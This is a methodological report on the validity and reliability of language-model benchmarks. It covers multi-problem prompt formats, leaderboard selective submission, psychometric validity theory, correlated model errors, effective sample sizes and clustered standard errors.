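A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and −1 means reversed rankings. The average tau over all 276 pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 without preparation and 0.76 with it, and agreement rose in 274 of the pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order 76% of the time without preparation and 88% with it (own calculation).

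| Rankings compared | Average tau, models as they came | Average tau, after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Prediction of new text with the 24 benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The second row shows that even two benchmarks in the same subject agreed only modestly when models were tested without preparation. This undermines the common advice to pick a benchmark close to one's own application.

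The last row is about perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and online forum posts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. For base models, which have not had instruction tuning, perplexity before the extra training predicted how the models ranked on the benchmarks after it, with an average tau of 0.78. This makes it unlikely that the extra training simply created the agreement. For instruction-tuned models, the average tau was only 0.51.

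Pan and colleagues tested 34 models on problems given one at a time and on the same problems combined into REST prompts. The two rankings have a tau of 0.59 (own calculation), only slightly above the 0.52 between two different benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different groups of models, but combining problems in one prompt seems to reorder models almost as much as switching to another benchmark does.

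Equal preparation takes a lot of computing, many newer benchmarks have no training examples, and some companies do not easily let outsiders train their models. It also measures what a model could do after adaptation, while somebody who wants to use a model as it is needs to know what it can do now. The agreement after the training may also mostly reflect that bigger models learn more, which is little help in choosing between two models of the same size. The largest models in the study have 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and after the training one dimension accounted for 86% of the variance in scores, up from 70%. That dimension rises with the amount of computing that went into a model.

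To find out what the REST reversals mean, someone could use the same method, briefly training AReaL-boba-RL-7B and its parent on prompts with several problems and then repeating the test. If AReaL-boba-RL-7B regained its lead, REST had measured a lack of practice with such prompts. If it stayed behind, the difference would be harder to dismiss as a lack of practice.

### A wide spread can come from the wrong trait

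Differences between models are useful only if they are differences in something that the tester cares about. Take the earlier group of near-equals, with a standard deviation of 1 point in true scores, 3 points of error and a reliability of 0.1. Suppose that a new format brings in a second trait, unrelated to ability, on which the models differ with a standard deviation of 8 points. The reliability of the scores is then

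(1² + 8²) / (1² + 8² + 3²) = 65 / 74 ≈ 0.88

The new test now ranks models by the second trait, and the correlation between scores and ability has fallen from 0.32 to 0.12 (own calculation with invented figures). The test still looks far better than the old one, because it spreads the models out and gives nearly the same order when repeated.

Verbosity could be such a trait in REST. All the answers to a prompt have to fit into one output, so a model that writes at length about the first problem has less room for the others. Pan and colleagues found that models with high REST scores tend to use fewer tokens on the first problem, and that models trained to reason briefly kept more of their accuracy. L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, one of these briefer models, scores 83.4% on single MATH500 problems, the same as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Under REST it scores 73.2%, against 42.5% for the other model.

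Pan and colleagues reply that running out of space cannot be the whole explanation, because raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made hardly any difference and models often failed well within the limit. They also regard the ability to divide effort among problems as part of what REST should measure. That is fair if REST is meant to test how well models handle several problems at once. A buyer may also be glad to know which models give needlessly long answers, since these take more time and cost more. But this argument is a weaker defence of REST as a way to "revitalize" old mathematics benchmarks, because then the buyer expects the new ranking to reflect mathematical ability.

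The spread in scores alone cannot show which of these a tester has. To find out, the tester would have to compare equally verbose models, or give each problem its own fixed token limit, and see how much of the new ranking remains.

### When developers choose which results to submit

A ranking can also go wrong when the test itself is sound. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. On the Arena's scale,

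P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are the two models' scores. A lead of 17 points corresponds to winning 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 points to winning 64% (own calculation).

Singh and colleagues found that a few companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site and could then publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. This inflates scores because every score includes some luck, and the highest of many usually includes a lot of good luck. If ten variants are equally good and the random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average (own calculation). A developer that submits only one variant doesn't get this boost and may rank below a weaker competitor.

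As a test, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model to the Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which made these models and competes on the Arena.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had reported simulated gains of about 100 points with 10 variants in one place and about 50 points with 20 variants in another. LMArena, which runs the site, says these figures depend entirely on how much variation one assumes. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the advantage fades as new votes come in after release. It adds that any developer may test variants, and that the confidence intervals of the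 two identical models overlap.

The last point is correct, but it does not make the ranking reliable. If two copies of one model can end up with four others between them, places that close together mean very little. A difference of 11 points is hardly noticeable to a user but is enough to change places in a crowded list. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained that an earlier reply from the Arena had skipped the main issue, that companies can try dozens of models and keep the bad scores private. LMArena has since said it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes are in, if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel.

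*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) examines a statistical remedy in which developers rank their own models in advance. The model a developer ranks second can then never score above the one ranked first, so a lucky variant gains nothing. The incentive to submit many variants also shrinks as votes accumulate. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that a leaderboard winner's score is too high even when developers don't act strategically, because luck helps a model reach the top. Halving the excess takes roughly four times as many tasks.

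Developers can also train for a ranking. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with and without data from the Arena, then tested it on ArenaHard, an automatic test made from Arena prompts. The model won 23.5% of comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, while other tasks showed little benefit. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. That is true, although ArenaHard scores correlate at 98.6% with Arena scores. Evidently a test's scores can agree almost perfectly with another ranking and still be raised by training on one type of prompt.

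None of this has distorted REST in the same way, because Pan and colleagues ran the tests themselves and no developer could withhold a bad score. This protection would weaken if companies began to advertise REST results. They could then train on prompts with several problems, or pick the variant that writes the shortest answers.

### What a ranking should predict

If the scores have no meaning of their own, a ranking is useful only if it predicts something else. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for single-problem benchmarks, models' ranking on one predicts their ranking on others once all models have had the same preparation. This predicts more test results, but not an outcome that users care about for its own sake, such as how many customers' problems a model solves.

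REST reports no such outcome. Pan and colleagues motivate it with a tutoring system that has to answer a pupil's new question while correcting an earlier misunderstanding, and with technical support for users who report several faults at once. They do not test whether models with higher REST scores do better at either task. Wang and colleagues compared their multi-problem scores only with other benchmark scores.

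The scores of the four API models provide a small check on whether a REST ranking carries over to other subjects. Under REST, DeepSeek-R1 ranks first in mathematics and last in both science and coding. In science it was already last on single problems, so the REST format did not cause its low rank. In coding it was second on single tasks and fell to last when tasks shared a prompt. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results do not support the idea that REST ranks models by a general ability to handle several problems at once.

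A better test would focus on the 116 pairs of models that change order between the two formats, since the other pairs cannot show which format is right. For example, one could give AReaL-boba-RL-7B and its parent the same few hundred support requests, each with several unrelated questions, and count how many requests each model resolves completely. The single-problem results predict that AReaL-boba-RL-7B would win narrowly, while the REST results predict that it would clearly lose. If REST correctly predicted the better model in most such pairs, there would be good reason to trust its ranking for this kind of work, even if nobody could say what a score of 60.8% means.

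## The case that consistent scores can still measure the wrong thing

A company that only wants support requests resolved can choose its model by any score that predicts how well the model will resolve them. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) similarly describes employers who don't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something they do care about. But often there is no outcome that everyone would accept as the standard. Nobody can check a test score against a record of how anxious a person really is, or how well a model understands film reviews.

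Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a network of statements about how people who have the attribute behave in various situations. Testers check predictions derived from that network. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester claims the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat.

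Repeating the experiment at twenty universities would not answer this objection, because ambitious students would sweat at all of them. Cronbach and Meehl's example answers it with other kinds of evidence. The scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45) and with how much painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking (0.55). If the test measured ambition, the scores should also correlate with social class, career aims and values, but they hardly do.

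Correct predictions about very different kinds of behaviour count for more than the same number of predictions about similar ones. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that "high internal consistency may lower validity". They mention a test of how well people interpret data, where scores depended strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", which makes the answers to different questions agree.

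### Two abilities in two formats

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a procedure for checking whether a test measures the intended trait. They treat every test as a "trait-method unit", whose score depends on both the trait and the method used to test it. A tester with only one trait and one method cannot separate the two influences, so the procedure requires at least two of each.

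For language models, the traits could be judging sentiment and judging grammar. The formats could be writing a label for each text and listing the numbers of the texts in each class. This gives four tests. If the scores mainly reflect the two abilities, and these are largely unrelated, the correlations across models should look like this:

| | Sentiment, labels | Grammar, labels | Sentiment, lists | Grammar, lists |
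|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, labels | very high | | | |
| Grammar, labels | low | very high | | |
| Sentiment, lists | high | lowest | very high | |
| Grammar, lists | lowest | high | low | very high |

The "very high" entries are reliabilities, the correlations of a test with a repetition of itself. The two "high" entries, where the ability is the same and the format differs, matter most for validity. Campbell and Fiske want them to be clearly above zero and above the "lowest" entries. Ideally they should also exceed the "low" entries, where two different abilities share a format. Psychologists call it a method effect when a shared format raises those correlations.

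A method effect can make scores on two tests correlate even when the tests measure unrelated abilities. Suppose that 30% of the variance in each test's scores comes from the ability being tested, 50% from skill with the format and 20% from random error, and that all of these are unrelated. Sentiment and grammar scores will then correlate at 0.50 when both tests use lists, even if the two abilities are unrelated. Scores for the same ability tested in two formats will correlate at only 0.30. Each test will still have a respectable reliability of 0.80 (own calculation with invented figures).

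Campbell and Fiske found many real cases of this. In one study of rats, an activity wheel served to measure both hunger and thirst. The two measures correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each did with its own repetition (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger in a different apparatus. Another case has exactly two abilities and two formats, namely knowledge of mechanical and of electrical facts, which people showed by answering verbal or pictorial questions:

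| What two tests have in common | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and format (reliability) | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Knowledge only | 0.61 and 0.51 |
| Format only | 0.63 and 0.64 |
| Neither | 0.49 and 0.45 |

Sharing a format produced slightly more agreement than sharing a subject. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that the format accounted for a little over 21% of the systematic variance and the subject for a little over 11%. Another 61% was common to all four tests. Campbell and Fiske point out that this common part could reflect practical experience with machines or another method effect, since all four tests used multiple-choice questions and the same answer sheets.

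They also place reliability and validity on one scale, where reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. By this standard, agreement among benchmarks that all use the same prompt templates is closer to reliability than to validity, however many benchmarks there are.

### Labelling texts and listing them

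Wang and colleagues' tasks allow a rough version of this comparison. A model has to make the same three judgements whether it labels three film reviews or lists which are positive and which are negative. Yet accuracy was much lower when models listed texts by class than when they labelled each one, especially when they listed only one class per prompt.

The scores for ten-problem prompts in Wang and colleagues' 2024 version cover seven models, six benchmarks and both formats. These are the average correlations across the seven models between batch classification and listing one class per prompt (own calculation):

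| What two scores have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 0.71 |
| Format only, both labels | 0.38 |
| Format only, both lists | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.57 |

Scores from the same benchmark agree across formats, which counts in favour of both formats. But a model's listing score on one benchmark correlates as strongly with its listing scores on other benchmarks as with its labelling score on the same texts. Listing scores therefore seem to partly reflect something that has little to do with the particular classification task. This could be skill at making lists. It could also be general competence, since GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B do well at nearly everything, and even scores that share neither benchmark nor format have a correlation of 0.57. The labelling scores also lie closer together, so random error lowers their correlations more. With only seven models, a single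 correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.95.

Scores may drop because the listing format also measures something besides classification, such as keeping track of numbers, or because models have a real weakness in classification that the labelling format hid. Wang and colleagues considered both explanations and tried to decide between them with a simplified listing test that replaced each news item with its correct label.

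The three models that scored close to 100% on the test can clearly write lists of numbers, so a basic inability to produce that format doesn't explain their errors on the real listing tasks. If listing adds almost no errors, these models should score about as well on those tasks as in batch classification, where they scored 86 to 87% on the news benchmark. They scored 19 to 39 points lower with one class per prompt, and 8 to 18 points lower with all classes in one prompt (own calculation). Wang and colleagues interpret this failure to combine labeling and listing as a lack of true understanding. They add that people could arguably label and list three or five texts equally well, but they did not test any people.

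The simplified test leaves another format explanation open, which is the scoring rule. In batch classification, the model chooses one of four news topics for each item. When it lists one topic per prompt, it decides four times whether the item belongs, and it gets credit only if all four decisions are right. If each decision is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, accuracy is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

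which is also GPT-4's score on this task. With two classes it would be 0.9², or 81% (own calculation). A model that was slightly unsure about many items would therefore lose a lot of points through the rule alone. In the simplified test there was nothing to be unsure about, so the rule could do no harm. The observed drops fit this explanation roughly. They average 25 points on the four benchmarks with two classes, 42 on SNLI with three and 31 on the news items with four (own calculation).

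Whether the rule is right to penalise a model for counting the same review as both positive and negative depends on the purpose of the test. For someone who asks a model which of today's complaints concern billing and then which concern delivery, this kind of double counting is a real mistake and the penalty is right. Campbell and Fiske would agree that purpose matters, since what one tester regards as an unwanted habit of responding may be the trait that another wants to measure. But Wang and colleagues' conclusion about understanding concerns classification in general, so the rule's effect is a source of error when testing that conclusion.

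A direct way to separate the two interpretations would be to drop the lists and ask the model whether a single review is positive, then ask in a separate prompt whether the same review is negative. If contradictions remained about as common, that would show that models judge the same text differently depending on the question. If contradictions nearly disappeared, that would show that making lists had caused them.

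Coaching could also help show what the scores measure. Cronbach and Meehl write that if coaching raises test scores without improving schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Similarly, one could train a model briefly on listing prompts and see whether it also becomes more consistent when it answers single questions about a text. If only its listing scores rose, those scores would mostly have reflected practice with the format.

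### When another agreeing result adds support

The drop occurred in all seven models, but that is not enough to settle the matter. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* uses the history of Brownian motion to explain why. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. He first suspected their unusual shape, but pollen from other plants moved as well. Inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx, also moved, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Physicists later varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. Almost eighty years after Brown's discovery, Einstein explained the motion by collisions with the molecules of the liquid.

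These experiments were not strictly independent, since most of them shared nearly all of their equipment and a success with one kind of pollen made success with the next more likely. According to Schupbach, each counted because it could discriminate between the favoured explanation, which led one to expect motion, and some surviving rival, which led one to expect none. Once Brown had seen several kinds of pollen move, another kind added little, however different the plant, because no serious rival predicted that it would stay still.

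Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, similarly conclude that differences in materials, assumptions or theories do not by themselves make evidence diverse enough. Harris accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it works in many cases where scientific models agree, such as climate models, because the agreement is a fact about the models and scientists use it to draw conclusions about the world. This objection applies less to tests of language models, since the testers want to explain the models' own behaviour.

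A small calculation shows how much depends on what the rivals predict. Suppose that a real weakness in ability would make any given model lose accuracy on the listing tasks with probability 0.95, and that an awkward format would do so with probability 0.90. Each model that loses accuracy then favours the weakness by 0.95 to 0.90. For seven models, and on the generous assumption that they are independent,

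(0.95 / 0.90)⁷ ≈ 1.5

so seven agreeing results favour the weakness by only about 1.5 to 1. Someone who started out undecided should now give it a probability of about 59%.

A single experiment of the kind described above, in which the tester asks about one review at a time, can provide as much support as 41 independent agreeing models. If contradictions would persist with probability 0.9 under a real weakness and 0.1 under an awkward format, and they do persist, the result favours the weakness by 9 to 1. The probabilities are invented and the calculations are this report's own, but the imbalance does not depend on the exact figures. When both explanations predict a drop almost equally well, more drops do little to distinguish them.

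On the same numbers, a model without a drop is stronger evidence than a model with one. It would count 2 to 1 against the weakness (0.05 against 0.10), more than cancelling the support from seven models with a drop.

None of this weakens the evidence that the drop is real. The seven agreeing models are weak evidence only about its cause.

### How often developers check validity

To find out how common such checks are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model reduced these to 522 by applying three criteria. Twenty-nine experts then selected the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

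| Share of the papers that | |
|---|---|
| define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| present any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| compare the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| compare models with people | 32.4% |
| use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues judged that 47.8% of the definitions were for concepts with many possible definitions or no clear one, such as harmlessness. The 53.4% is a generous count of papers with validity evidence, because it includes those that only argue that their tasks resemble real work. However, a benchmark can be valid even if its developers never discuss validity.

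The reviewers' judgements were only moderately reliable. For 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences of a few points between these percentages therefore mean little, but 16% would still be a minority after any plausible correction.

They recommend, among other remedies, testing format skills separately. About a fifth of the benchmarks require structured answers such as JSON. Wang and colleagues' simplified listing test is a good example of a separate check. Their final template for listing one class at a time also required JSON, but this task was still the hardest under an earlier template that let the models write the numbers line by line, so JSON is unlikely to be the only cause of the drop.

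### What averages hide about single problems

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers cannot diagnose many validity problems without item-level data, a record of each model's answer to each problem. Average accuracy on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, has risen steadily, but developers cannot tell from the average alone whether models have become more capable or have seen the questions in training. School examiners routinely try out each question on a sample of pupils and check the results before using it. If strong pupils miss a question more often than weak ones, for instance, the answer key may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues want AI benchmark questions to be checked in the same way and have started OpenEval, a public collection of item-level results.

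Multi-problem evaluation shows why such records are useful. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 reviews correctly when each has its own prompt, and also 80 when they share prompts. It may have got the same 80 right both times. But if its errors in the two formats were unrelated, it would get only about 64 right both times and another 32 right in one format but not the other (own calculation). The averages would be the same in both cases, but in the second case the format would largely determine which reviews the model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues' comparison of errors by class could not detect this difference.

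Item-level records could also help explain the contradictions in the listing tasks. If models mostly put borderline reviews, such as "Not half as dull as I had feared", in both classes, the scoring rule is probably counting ordinary uncertainty as error. If they do this just as often with clear ones, such as "A warm and funny film", they are more likely losing track of the list.

But item-level data from a single format would miss the kind of error that worried Campbell and Fiske. When every problem in a benchmark has the same format, skill with that format raises the correlations between all the problems. Each problem then looks good because models that do well on it also do well on the rest. Detecting this error requires item-level data on the same problems in at least two formats.

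### How much validation is enough

Full validation is a lot to ask of people testing models that may be out of date within months. There is always another explanation to rule out. Campbell and Fiske admit that nobody can show that a trait differs from all other traits, and Cronbach and Meehl accept that no developer can run every possible test of an interpretation. If benchmarks had to be completely validated before use, there would be none, and people would choose models by reputation or by trying a few prompts, methods that haven't been validated either.

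The thermometer is a good precedent for using a measure before a theory explains it. At first, Cronbach and Meehl explain, people could judge heat only by touch, and a column of mercury was worth looking at because it roughly agreed with touch. It then turned out to be better than touch, because different observers got the same reading and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading every time. The theory of why mercury expands with heat came later. If people had insisted on having that theory first, they would have gone without a useful instrument, and perhaps without some of the observations that led to the theory.

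This is a fair defence of using multi-problem evaluation before anyone fully understands its scores. But the thermometer was trustworthy partly because observers agreed on its readings and partly because it revealed regularities, such as fixed melting points, that touch could not. Listing scores would have similar support if they predicted something that labelling scores do not, such as how often a model files a customer's complaint in two places at once.

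A new benchmark doesn't always have to be validated from scratch. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a questionnaire that compares a student's interests with those of people in various occupations. If thirty of its scales had each predicted students' later careers, it would be unreasonable to distrust the thirty-first. Similarly, if listing scores predicted filing errors for reviews, news items and complaints, a tester could reasonably rely on them for another kind of text. Campbell and Fiske call agreement between two clearly different methods a satisfactory minimum and regard validation as part of a continuing effort to improve tests.

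How much evidence a test needs also depends on how it is used. Cronbach and Meehl accept an unvalidated test as a source of suggestions to confirm by other means, but not as the basis for a final decision. Wang and colleagues' listing tasks already work well as a source of suggestions. The suggestion that the drop reflects "an inherent capability limitation" of language models needs evidence that the format and scoring rule could not have produced the drop.

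## How many independent observations many models and benchmarks provide

The 42 pairings of seven models and six benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' results are not independent, because each model appears in six pairings, each benchmark appears in seven, and the models resemble one another. Two earlier calculations treated the pairings as independent, which made the agreement in the results look very strong. The mean of the 42 accuracies had a standard error of only 0.6 points, and the probability that all 42 comparisons would go the same way by chance was about 1 in 4 trillion.

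### From correlation to an effective number

Suppose that a tester averages n results with equal variance, and that the average correlation between two of them is r. The variance of the mean is then 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be if the results were independent. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of observations:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

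This is how many independent results would give an equally precise mean. If r is 0, it equals n. If r is 1, every result is a copy of the others and the effective number is 1. For any r above 0, it can never exceed 1/r, however many results the tester collects (own calculation):

| Average correlation | 7 models | 13 models | 34 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 13 | 34 | none |
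| 0.1 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5 between models, the 13 models in Wang and colleagues' study are equivalent to about 1.9 independent models. The 34 models in REST are also equivalent to about 1.9, so the 21 additional models add less than a tenth of an independent observation.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models vote on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. If the models had voted independently, the number of yes votes per package would have had a variance of 0.38. The actual variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large, so the five models provided about as much information as 5 / 3.1, or about 1.6, independent models. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.52 between the models' votes (own calculation).

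### What the results have in common

Models can share ancestors and training data. AReaL-boba-RL-7B and Light-R1-7B-DS both descend from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and REST includes all three. Of the seven models in Wang and colleagues' classification tests, two come from Meta, two from Mistral AI and two from OpenAI. The seventh, Vicuna, is Meta's older Llama 2 further trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it is related to both the Meta and OpenAI models. Different developers also train on much of the same public web text.

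Benchmarks overlap too. Five of the twelve reasoning benchmarks consist of simple arithmetic word problems. To test mixed prompts, Wang and colleagues made six combinations of ten benchmarks from the twelve, so any two combinations share at least eight. Each combination gives 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30 benchmark scores over the five task sizes, for a total of 180 across the six combinations and 540 across the three model settings (own calculation). The first two benchmarks in a combination appear at all five task sizes, so each accounts for five of that combination's 30 scores.

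Prompts also reuse problems, since each larger prompt contains the smaller ones from the same set. If a model answered every shared problem the same way in both, its scores on five-problem and ten-problem prompts would correlate at √(5/10), or 0.71. The average correlation over all pairs of the five task sizes for single texts would be 0.50, making the five sizes equivalent to roughly 1.7 independent ones (own calculation). The true correlations are probably lower, because answers change with the size of the prompt. But the largest prompts share problems with one another. One hundred prompts with 100 film reviews each need 10,000 reviews, and SST-2 has only 1,821, so the average review appears five or six times.

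Separate papers can contain the same observations. The 2025 workshop paper describes itself as reaffirming an earlier finding about batch classification, but its average accuracies for single texts and for batches already appear in Wang and colleagues' first version from 2024. This part is therefore the same experiment published again, not a replication.

### How often models make the same mistakes

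*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. For 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% if models picked wrong answers at random. For 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks. The two results are not fully independent, because both leaderboards use questions from MMLU.

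Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead two otherwise unrelated models. The correlation reduces the effective number of independent observations whatever its cause.

When two models both answered a question wrong, being from the same company raised the chance that they gave the same wrong answer by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Accuracy made a bigger difference on HELM. Two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both missed, compared with 60% for two models of average accuracy (own calculation from Kim and colleagues' regression). High agreement can also reveal links between models from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the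 questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven families. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences of the kind in SNLI, where the question is whether one sentence follows from the other. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the panel was worth

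9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent models. At that correlation, no number of models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

Choosing models from different families hardly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.9, because the best models tended to miss the same hard pairs.

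But the effective number of models in a group depends on what is being measured. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on three datasets of this kind. Counting only right and wrong answers gave about two effective votes. The panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 independent human judgements when measured by how closely the models' mix of answers matched the mix among human annotators, and between 4.2 and 6.5 when measured by how varied the models' deviations from the human answers were.

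Kohli's 2.2 therefore should not be applied directly to multi-problem evaluation, because Kohli's correlation concerns which sentence pairs the models misjudge, while Wang and colleagues' conclusion concerns how accuracy changes with the format. Two models can misjudge the same reviews and still lose very different amounts of accuracy when the format changes. With ten problems per prompt, GPT-4 lost 16 points and Vicuna lost 46 when the task changed from labelling texts to listing one class at a time. How much evidence the agreement about this loss provides depends on how the losses themselves vary.

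### Seven models or four families

A sign test uses only the direction of each loss. If the format made no difference, each model's accuracy would be as likely to rise as to fall. The probability that all seven models would change in the same direction is then

2 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.016

which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. But Wang and colleagues count these seven models as four families. If models in one family share whatever makes them lose accuracy, the family is the better unit, and four out of four gives

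2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

Grouping Vicuna with Meta's models leaves three families and a probability of 0.25 (own calculations).

These values are higher because there are few units, not because the units disagree. A two-sided sign test needs at least six units to get below 0.05, even if all of them agree. It also treats Vicuna's 46-point loss the same as a loss of a tenth of a point. There is little doubt that the tested models did worse in the listing format. GPT-4's scores alone rest on 6,000 classifications in each format, even if some texts occur more than once. It is uncertain whether a model from a new family would also lose accuracy, and the evidence on that question comes from only four families, so it is much weaker than the 42 pairings suggest.

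### Nine differences in 180 comparisons

Wang and colleagues argue that models make similar errors in single and batch prompts, citing a significant difference in only nine of 180 combinations. The number of comparisons is a problem here too, because chance would produce about as many significant differences.

Seven models, six benchmarks and five task sizes make 210 combinations. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues exclude one, Vicuna with 100 news items per prompt, because the prompts were too long for the model. The resulting total of 209 also fits the appendix's percentages for another comparison of single and batch prompts (own calculation). They do not explain why another 29 combinations are missing. They may have left out Vicuna altogether, which would give exactly the remaining 180, but that is a guess. The overall rate of significant differences would be 4% if none of the missing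 29 showed one and 18% if all of them did.

Even if every result were non-significant, this would not prove that the errors are the same, because a test can miss real differences when there are few errors to compare. Suppose a model makes 250 errors on single reviews, half of them negative reviews mistaken for positive ones, and 125 errors in 100 batch prompts with five reviews each. If the true share of this mistake rises to 60% in batches, the test will detect the change slightly less than half the time; if it rises to 55%, only about 15% of the time (own calculation with invented figures).

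The rate of false alarms here is also not exactly 5%, because the chi-squared test that Wang and colleagues used treats all errors as independent. Large prompts lead to the same review being counted several times, which makes false alarms more likely. But many of the same reviews appear in both formats, and a review that is hard in one is often hard in the other, which makes false alarms less likely. All five task sizes are also compared with the same single-problem errors, so one unusual set of errors can affect all five results.

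An equivalence test would address the question directly. The tester chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 percentage points in the share of one kind of mistake, and concludes that the formats are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points. With 250 and 125 errors, a 95% interval would extend about 11 points in each direction even if the observed shares were identical (own calculation), so the data could not establish equivalence.

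*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines equivalence tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. Wang and colleagues could run a similar test by regrouping the same reviews into new batches of the same size. The share of significant differences between the two sets of batches would be a better baseline than the nominal 5%.

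### Standard errors for grouped answers

When answers come in groups, a tester can allow for this with clustered standard errors, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. One first calculates the ordinary standard error, SE. One then takes every pair of answers from the same group and multiplies their deviations from the overall mean. If answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, these products are positive on average and the standard error grows:

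clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here n is the number of answers, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different answers from the same group, and s̄ is the mean score. The sum counts each pair in both orders.

Suppose a model receives four prompts with three film reviews each. It classifies all the reviews in three prompts correctly, but loses its place in the fourth and gets all three wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. Treating the 12 answers as independent gives a standard error of 12.5 points. Because the answers within each prompt are either all right or all wrong, the clustered standard error is 21.7 points, the same as for four independent answers (own calculation).

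The correction for clustering can be large. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In Miller's example, clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones (own calculations from Miller's figures).

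Many evaluations leave this step out. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing found in 2026 that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. The methods for avoiding this are old, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) now applies them to comparisons of many models on many benchmarks.

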